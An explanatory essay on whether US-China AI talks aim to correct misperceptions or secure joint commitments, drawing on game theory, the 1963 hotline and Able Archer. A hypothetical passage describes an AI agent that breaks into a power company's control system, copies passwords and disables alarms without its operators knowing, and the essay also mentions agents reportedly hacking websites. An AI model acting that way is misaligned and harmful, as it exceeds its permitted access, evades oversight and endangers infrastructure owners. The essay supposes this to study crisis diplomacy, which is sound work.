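# What government talks on AI risk are for: correcting misperceptions or producing joint commitments

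## The two aims of government talks on AI risk

Government talks on AI risk are official meetings in which states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers include AI-assisted hacking, bioweapons, military uses of AI, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their operators' control. The most important talks are between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November.

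People disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in New York on 10 November 2026 that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri wrote in an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two governments had agreed to talk about risk and should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had already gone further in September, when they said that the two countries must pace the technology's development (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Both presidents rejected the idea.

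These positions reflect two aims. The first is to correct misperceptions, which are false beliefs about another state's intentions, capabilities, rules or understanding of a risk. Talks with this aim succeed if each government comes away with a more accurate picture of the other and some way of checking alarming news before acting on it. Neither has to promise anything about its own AI. The second aim is to produce joint commitments, which are things both states say they will do or refrain from doing. Talks with this aim succeed only if the states then behave differently than they otherwise would have.

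Talks can achieve either aim without the other. Two governments may understand each other well and still keep racing, because each has correctly concluded that the other will not stop. Or they may announce a pledge that each interprets differently, which creates a new misperception. Few officials pursue only one of the aims, though. In the same speech, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which is close to Abiri's subject but without the obligation.

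### From an exchange of views to verified limits

Government talks can have several outcomes between changing only beliefs and producing a treaty that restricts what states may build. The least demanding is an exchange of views, in which officials explain their policies and raise their worries. The Geneva meeting was such an exchange. It ended without a joint statement, a common project or any new rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the analyst's newsletter Geopolitechs.

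A shared vocabulary requires more, because both sides have to agree on what each term means. Experts in unofficial talks have done most of this work so far. In February 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, brought together more than 40 people in Munich and spent part of the meeting clarifying terms around "loss of control" (CISS, 2026).

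Notification means telling the other side about a dangerous event that could affect it or that it could mistake for an attack. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and messages still went mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

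Governments make parallel statements when each affirms the same principle without signing a common text. In Lima in November 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Rules of conduct go beyond principles by prescribing behaviour in a particular situation. The American and Chinese militaries, for example, have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Officers from both sides reviewed a year of practice under these rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). A comparable rule for AI might require each government to keep autonomous agents out of the other's power grids.

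Verified limits are the most demanding outcome. They cap what a state may build or deploy and let the other side check compliance. For AI, this could be a cap on the computing power used to train a single model, with inspectors in the data centres. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

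Notification falls in the middle of this range and serves both aims. A promise to notify is a joint commitment, but it doesn't limit anyone's technology. It only makes conduct easier to read, and diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. The incident channel can therefore be supported both by people who want limits on AI and see it as a beginning, and by people who want no limits and see it as sufficient. Verification also serves both aims, because inspectors who enter a rival's data centres to enforce a cap will learn a good deal about what the rival can do, probably more than they would from any conversation.

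### What governments can get wrong about each other's AI

The hardest belief to correct is about intent, namely whether the other government is racing for a decisive lead or would slow down if its rival did. Forlini reported that the American companies' call for a slowdown came across in China as an attempt by the United States to keep its lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". A sincere proposal to slow down is hard for outsiders to distinguish from a ploy to stay ahead, because a freeze favours whoever is in front, whatever the motive.

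Misjudged capability also matters, partly because it affects whether governments talk at all. Geopolitechs reproduced a May 2026 Fox News interview in which Trump said "we are leading China by a lot" and described Xi as very surprised by American progress. Chan suggests that this confidence gives Trump more room to approve AI discussions. If so, evidence of a narrower gap could correct a misperception but make talks less welcome. Governments may also suspect each other's motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former US officials that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. One side may therefore see spying where the other sees an effort to correct a misperception, and so have a reason to say little.

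Each government also has beliefs about how seriously the other takes the dangers of AI and what it does about them. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or method of governance they discussed. They graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, American and Chinese standards documents largely agree on what it means for an AI system to be transparent to its users.

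This is decent evidence against the belief that either country ignores AI risk. It is much weaker evidence of what happens in practice, since a ministry or company may publish a standard and then neglect it. The American evidence is also partly out of date, because a significant part of it came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

Some misperceptions come from unclear terms. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* says that "AI" has no specific meaning in many US-China meetings and may cover anything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. The dialogue's own name is also unclear. The White House stated that the leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more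 capable than people, so a listener who took the American name literally could think that present-day systems were off the agenda. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether another term, "incident", covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

A mistake about the cause of an incident could do the most damage in the least time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

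In a hypothetical case, an American software firm sets an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own network, but someone has left the copy connected to the internet. The agent follows a supplier's login into the control system of a power company in Guangdong. It copies passwords and turns off the alarms because they keep interrupting its task. Chinese analysts see an intruder that works very fast from American servers, targets a system that would matter in a war, and hides its activity. They conclude that a US military unit is preparing an attack. Nobody in the US government has heard of the agent, and the firm's engineers are asleep and don't know what it has done.

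Suppose that Beijing now calls Washington. A guilty government would also deny responsibility, so a denial alone changes little. It would be more credible if American officials could name the firm within hours, have the agent stopped while Chinese analysts watched the intrusion end, and hand over its logs. It would also be more credible if Chinese officials already knew from earlier meetings that agents sometimes behave like this. Those meetings serve the first aim, correcting misperceptions. A duty to keep logs and to answer within a fixed time is a joint commitment, and without one the call may well fail. If such accidents happened every month, Beijing would become less willing to accept explanations and would start asking for rules on how American firms test their agents. A government that has learned to expect runaway agents may also mistake a real attack for an accident if the attacker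 disguises it as one.

### How official talks work

The presidents agree at a summit to hold talks, and their officials then settle the agenda, topics and participants. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two teams did this for the round due in November 2026 partly online and partly in person, within their trade negotiations.

After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Officials write readouts for audiences at home as well as for the other side, and the two versions can differ in important ways. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the White House stated that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Brookings noted that China's official news agency, Xinhua, was more cautious, listing an AI dialogue as one area in which the leaders would enhance cooperation.

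The gap was wider after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is broader and vaguer. No written statement from the talks contained the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because only one side described the pledge, it is weak evidence of a joint commitment.

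Experts outside government also hold their own meetings, which diplomats call Track II. CISS and Brookings have run fourteen rounds since October 2019, and each institution has published three reports on AI terms (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, 2026). CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025 (CISS, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participants can try out wording that officials are not yet free to propose, and they often report back to their governments.

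It is hard to tell how much of this reaches official talks. After the 2023 summit, Brookings recommended, as an early win, a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions, and the presidents affirmed something very close to it at Lima. The timing is consistent with Brookings having influenced them, but also with the idea already being in circulation. CISS makes a more modest case for such contacts, based only on the first aim, correcting misperceptions. It argues that keeping channels open "may itself become an important form of risk mitigation".

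A government's choice of delegation also suggests what it wants from the talks. At Geneva, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led for China. Geopolitechs inferred that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk and that Beijing wanted to support the wider relationship. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the AI talks in September 2026, during consultations on economic and trade issues. Economic officials can also bargain over chips and tariffs, which makes it easier to trade an AI commitment for something else, and perhaps easier to withhold one until other demands are met. But delegations are only weak evidence of aims, since Bessent and He may have led the talks simply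 because they already had a working relationship when their presidents wanted talks.

### The dialogues that exist

The main government dialogue on AI is between the US and China. After Geneva the two governments held no further official AI talks until September 2026, and they set the next round for 27 November. UDN counts the September meeting as the first of the new series, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration described the November talks as the inaugural ones. At least two other governments have held official AI talks with China or plan to. British and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 20 May 2025, in a meeting co-chaired by the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. The ministry's readout, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes an exchange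 of views on policy and an agreement to coordinate on global AI governance and help developing countries build capacity. It doesn't mention incidents or crisis channels. ECNS's *China, UK to enhance relations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, offered to advance "institutional dialogues" and deepen cooperation on AI and other subjects. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that Australia and China agreed in November 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, asked for more than the 2025 British meeting had produced. Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* quotes Metreweli as saying of China, "We need not agree on everything," and reports Metreweli's view that the two sides could agree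 on hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that humans stay in control.

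## When talking can change what rival states do

Most of the theory behind government talks on AI comes from the study of arms races and war. In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. This includes hotlines as well as treaties. Later theorists argued that whether such cooperation is possible depends on why the two states are competing. Talks can reduce the fear each may have of the other, but they don't remove whatever each may stand to gain by getting ahead.

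### The security dilemma

Steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the best-known account of it. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. Any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

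False beliefs make the dilemma worse. A government that is arming only for defence may assume its rival knows this, and so take the rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By the 1970s, most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might really fear an American attack. Jervis thought this change partly explained why tension between the two countries had eased.

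In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis had linked such errors to psychology and described how they feed spirals of escalation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three problems in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. They use "misperception" only for a faulty view of what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. Most Americans, for instance, thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

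In their models, misunderstanding itself disrupts cooperation. The two sides eventually return to cooperation if both know that one of them has misread an action, but they can get stuck in permanent conflict if only the side that misread it knows what it thinks it saw. This is a good argument for an AI incident channel, since a government that reports what it believes has happened gives the other side a chance to correct any mistake.

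### A game of restraint and racing

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt is the simplest model of the problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit instead.

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table shows one state's payoff in each case, and its rival faces the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative.

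| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p exceeds 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3.

A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or race will race, because racing is worth 2.5 on average and restraint only 2. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both chose restraint. If talks raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain to 80 per cent, restraint becomes worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both choose restraint. Neither has promised anything, and the payoffs have not changed. This is the best case for talks that aim only to correct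 misperceptions.

A state also needs less trust if it is less vulnerable. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the state had better protected its power grids and banks, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis gives a Cold War example. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union built missiles that could survive an attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union could cooperate at less risk.

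### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The result changes if the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a lead in AI would bring a lasting military advantage. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p for every value of p. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but better information about each other's intentions won't produce restraint, because each would learn that the other means to race.

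Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made a similar distinction when he asked why states fight costly wars instead of settling. In one example, two states are bargaining over $100. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are sure they would win, each holds out for at least $80, and no split satisfies them both.

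Rival states that misjudge each other could in principle compare what they know and correct the error. Fearon argued that an information problem often prevents this, because leaders have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could hardly explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. A government with a secret lead in AI might have the same difficulty, since the most convincing proof could also show its rival how to catch up.

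Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which at least one state would have reason to break a deal that both prefer to war, even if they understand each other perfectly. A rising state, for example, can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and puts more weight on the commitment problem. That emphasis is reasonable if such a system would shift power suddenly and permanently, but much less so if rivals could catch up within months.

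A joint commitment can make restraint worthwhile if cheating is penalized. Suppose that both states pledge restraint, that each detects the other's cheating with probability d, and that a state caught cheating on a restrained rival loses L. The loss might come from new export controls or the collapse of a trade deal. Cheating is then worth 5 − dL on average and keeping the pledge is worth 4, so restraint can hold only if dL is above 1. If L is 4, the chance of detection must be above 1/4. If L is less than 1, even certain detection isn't enough.

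States still need some trust even with verification, however. With L at 4 and an even chance of detection, cheating is worth 3, the same as in the table. The states are back in the stag hunt, and each again needs to believe that the chance of the other showing restraint is above 2/3 before restraining itself. Talks that correct misperceptions are therefore still useful to people who want joint commitments, and they have a better chance of changing conduct once verification is in place.

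Repeated dealings can also discourage cheating. Jervis, drawing on Schelling, recommended breaking one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if the other cheats. But this doesn't work if a single betrayal settles the contest. Fearon compared such cases to a standoff between two gunslingers, where a man shot in the back can't retaliate in a later round. Small steps may therefore suit AI testing standards or incident reports better than a pledge to stop just short of a decisive technology.

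### Why a promise proves little

Even in the stag hunt, talking may not help. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player may want the other side to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. In the table, a state that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races too, so it gains by promising restraint even if it has already decided to race. It may be racing only because it doubts its rival, not out of greed. Since a state would promise restraint whether it planned to race or restrain, its rival can't infer its plans from the promise. Economists call statements that don't themselves change anyone's payoffs "cheap talk".

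The July 1914 crisis shows how little such statements can achieve. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, the warning had little effect in Berlin because the Germans knew that Russia had an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight. Germany's secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

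Fearon was more hopeful about the stag hunt and thought two states could easily solve it by communicating if coordination were really their only problem. Aumann's logic is sound, but Fearon's optimism has some experimental support. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* tested Aumann's claim in a laboratory by having one player send a message to the other. Coordination on the better outcome was strong when the sender chose the message before the action. This is only modest evidence about governments, which have far more to lose from a false promise than players in a laboratory.

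Cheap talk may also convey more when negotiations cover several subjects. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) modelled a state that threatens to fight over its demands. Cheap talk conveyed nothing when there was only one issue, but with two or more, the state could sometimes credibly communicate which mattered more to it. If something similar holds for AI, a government that presses hard on chips and gives way on tariffs reveals that chips matter more to it. This would be a reason to hold AI talks alongside trade negotiations, as the United States and China did in September 2026.

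### Signals that cost a cheat more

A state can make its intentions more believable by making a sacrifice that a state planning to cheat would find too great. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other in this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In the worked example, suppose a government doesn't know whether its rival is sincere, with the payoffs in the table, or an exploiter that would race even if the government showed restraint. Without reassurance, both sides race and get 2. If a signal persuades the government to show restraint, a sincere rival does the same and gets 4, a gain of 2, while an exploiter races and gets 5, a gain of 3. The signal must therefore lower the exploiter's payoff by more than 3 to keep it from bluffing, and lower the sincere state's payoff by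 less than 2 to be worth sending. A signal that lowers both payoffs by the same amount can't meet both conditions, because any amount large enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the sincere state.

Access to data centres might provide a credible signal of restraint. Suppose a state lets foreign engineers check how much computing power its largest data centres are using. If it is really holding back, it gives away some commercial secrets, which lowers its payoff by perhaps 1, to 3. An exploiter would have to abandon or seriously delay a hidden training run. If that lowers its payoff by 4, to 1, it would have done better to refuse the visit and race openly. The signal works because the visit lowers an exploiter's payoff more than a restrained state's.

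Kydd developed the argument in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and applied it to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps to disengage from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. Kydd argued that these steps eventually persuaded even suspicious observers, because an expansionist leader would not have taken them. In a crisis, states often send a different kind of signal, such as mobilising troops, which shows a willingness to fight. Fearon warned that such signals can make war more likely.

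Kydd also argued that two sincere states can always build trust, however little they start with, if they begin with an issue of the right importance. It must be minor enough for a sincere state to risk cooperating, but important enough that an exploiter will cheat. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and gave each one either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs but only the probability that their partner was benign, meaning the partner had stag hunt payoffs. Each pair played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

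Kydd's mechanism worked, but less well than his theory predicts. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60 per cent of the first-round decisions to cooperate, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 per cent, but fewer of them were willing to take the risk. As Kydd expected, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But when players began with little trust, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar a round, not diplomats, but Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes the failures harder to dismiss. If governments behave similarly, Washington and Beijing could fail to convince each other even if both were sincere.

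Public opinion may make it harder for talks to change what rival states do. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. An American president who accepts a Chinese gesture as genuine may therefore have trouble persuading voters that it is.

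### When the truth is bad news

Accurate information can also lead a state to race. Suppose a government enters talks 80 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint and leaves 40 per cent sure. In the stag hunt, restraint now has an expected payoff of 1.6 and racing 2.4, so the government races. If the rival was planning to race, the talks have corrected a misperception and probably saved the government from a damaging mistake, but they have also made cooperation less likely.

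People who understand the security dilemma may be especially slow to accept such news. Jervis warned that they are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started. Their policy might have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but it helped destroy Europe.

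Theorists disagree about how often states that don't want conflict end up in one. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that such cases are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this doesn't necessarily hold when states deal with each other over a long period. In their model, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when the chance of misreading any one action is close to zero. If Kydd is right, most rivals in conflict have a real quarrel, and better information alone could prevent fewer conflicts.

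### What the game leaves out

The worked example treats each country as a single player that controls its own AI. But private companies build most of the leading American systems, and a company may evade a limit that its government sincerely accepted. A rival therefore has to judge what officials intend and whether they can make companies comply. It also has to guess what the next government will do. Jervis noted that leaders can't bind their successors, and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is a recent example. A president who expects to win votes by beating China may also race even when mutual restraint would be better for the country.

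The payoffs are also uncertain. Nobody knows how much a lead in AI is worth or how dangerous a race would be for the winner. If Chinese scientists convinced American officials that a hurriedly built system was likely to escape its operators' control, the officials might lower their estimate of the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. That would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for them, even without inspections. Officials can revise the payoffs this way by learning more about the technology, but not by learning more about a rival's intentions. What they learn about the technology could also raise their estimate, if it convinces them that the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive advantage.

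## The Moscow-Washington hotline and later crisis lines

A government that misreads a rival's action may have only hours to discover its mistake before it responds. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals for such emergencies. Some people who want AI talks to improve communication without limiting AI now cite the hotline as a model. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the hotline was valuable for keeping adversaries in touch during crises, "not for producing arms control treaties".

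### From the Cuban missile crisis to a teletype link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had to wait hours for each other's messages. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long private letter suggesting that Soviet weapons could leave Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The last part reached Washington almost twelve hours after the American embassy in Moscow received the letter. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second message, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers couldn't tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or someone else was now making the decisions.

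The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports by commercial telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his staff could only pray that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat "with some girl" (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested one to American officials. Both governments had proposed better communications by July 1962, but Moscow would not separate the idea from its plan for general disarmament. After the crisis, Washington proposed the line again as a standalone measure. The two governments agreed to set it up in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva on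 20 June.

The hotline was a teletype, a machine that prints text typed at the other end, not the red telephone shown in films. According to Simon and Simon, the planners rejected a telephone because a leader might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be translated too hastily, while written messages would give both sides time to think.

The memorandum's annex routed messages by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The Soviet government wrote in Russian and the American government in English, and each gave the other four sets of teletype equipment for its own language. Each also prepared tapes with the encryption keys for the messages it sent. The Soviet government delivered its tapes through the American embassy in Moscow, and the American government delivered its tapes through the Soviet embassy in Washington.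 The two governments also agreed on how to split the rent for each stretch of cable.

Both governments promised to keep the line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to their leaders, but neither promised to reply. The line opened on 30 August 1963, and operators tested it every hour, sometimes with passages from literature. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool between US and Moscow* cites Howard Patrick, a linguist who helped operate the first machine, as saying that the line's first real message informed the Soviet government of Kennedy's assassination.

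### The Six-Day War

Most of the detailed evidence about the hotline comes from one week. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which either side used it during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access to the messages from only one, the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US State Department's official record.

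The Soviet Union, which backed Egypt and Syria, had helped start the crisis on 12 May by giving Egypt false information that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt then sent forces into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. On 28 May Johnson asked Kosygin through ordinary diplomatic channels to act in parallel with him to prevent a war, but got no answer. Neither leader used the hotline in those three weeks, when it might have done the most good.

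Israel attacked on 5 June, and a message from Kosygin reached the American terminal at the Pentagon at 7:59 that morning. According to the website The Liberty Incident, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House when he learned that it ended at the Pentagon. The archive copy of Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) shows that the president approved his reply at 8:47. Operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow received it at 8:59.

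Kosygin wanted Washington to press Israel to stop fighting, and Johnson replied that he was working for a ceasefire through the United Nations. Simon and Simon doubt that Kosygin's message was a sincere attempt to make peace. It was vague, and it mentioned only Egypt and Israel although Jordan and Syria had been fighting for hours. Before the war began, Kosygin had also asked how the hotline machine worked. Simon and Simon infer that Soviet leaders had drafted the message in advance, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies. This evidence is circumstantial, and they accept that Moscow may not have known about the other fronts.

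Over the next three days the line was more useful. Soviet newspapers had claimed that American aircraft joined the Israeli attack, and on 6 June Johnson suggested that Kosygin check his facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and Soviet media dropped the claim. But Kosygin didn't tell Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting the story. Kosygin had never believed it himself, so the exchange stopped some propaganda but didn't correct a misperception among top leaders.

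On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin, who hadn't heard about the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This is the best example of the line working as its designers intended, because Soviet or Egyptian crews might otherwise have seen American warplanes approaching Egypt with no explanation. No available record shows that those crews would have fired on the planes, so it is unknown whether the message prevented a clash.

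Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that if Israel didn't stop, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson made no counter-threat in his reply, writing that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and was about to stop fighting. He also ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move closer to Syria, where Soviet ships could see it. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

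Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm American reaction. They also found a disadvantage in the line's speed. During the exchange, Moscow told a KGB officer to find out informally how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened. He met an American official for lunch, too late for anything he learned to affect the leaders' messages. If the morning had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to decide without that information.

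### Able Archer and the war scare

The best-known possible misperception between nuclear powers after the Cuban crisis came in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations were already poor. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Unlike in earlier exercises, NATO used new message formats and simulated moving its forces through each stage of alert.

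Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The main official support for his account is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that won the review's release after 12 years, summarises its findings. The board drew on more than 75 interviews and concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike or to counterattack.

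American intelligence had picked up an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, decided not to raise American readiness. In 1989, shortly before retiring, he asked what might have happened if he had raised it. Two senior CIA officials conceded that another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert, which could have led to serious escalation. The board criticised American intelligence for assuming that Soviet leaders knew the United States would not start a war, the kind of error Jervis had described in the 1970s.

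Several historians doubt that there was much of a scare. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. East German officers had a detailed account of Able Archer beforehand and judged that the nuclear part didn't reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page in its report.

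Gordievsky had linked the alarm to RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles found that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and that its list of 292 warning signs wasn't final until 1986. A pre-emptive strike would have had to involve the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. Its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business, and nothing said at the second suggested a recent scare.

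Miles is more convincing than the board about the Soviet leadership. The board relied on American and British sources, and it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Miles's evidence has limits too, because the KGB's archives remain closed and many of his Soviet witnesses spoke years later. His evidence also doesn't rule out the alert that American intelligence detected. Air units could have raised their readiness as a precaution even if nobody in the Politburo expected an attack. The greater risk may have been that American commanders would match the Soviet alert and Soviet commanders would then respond to the American one.

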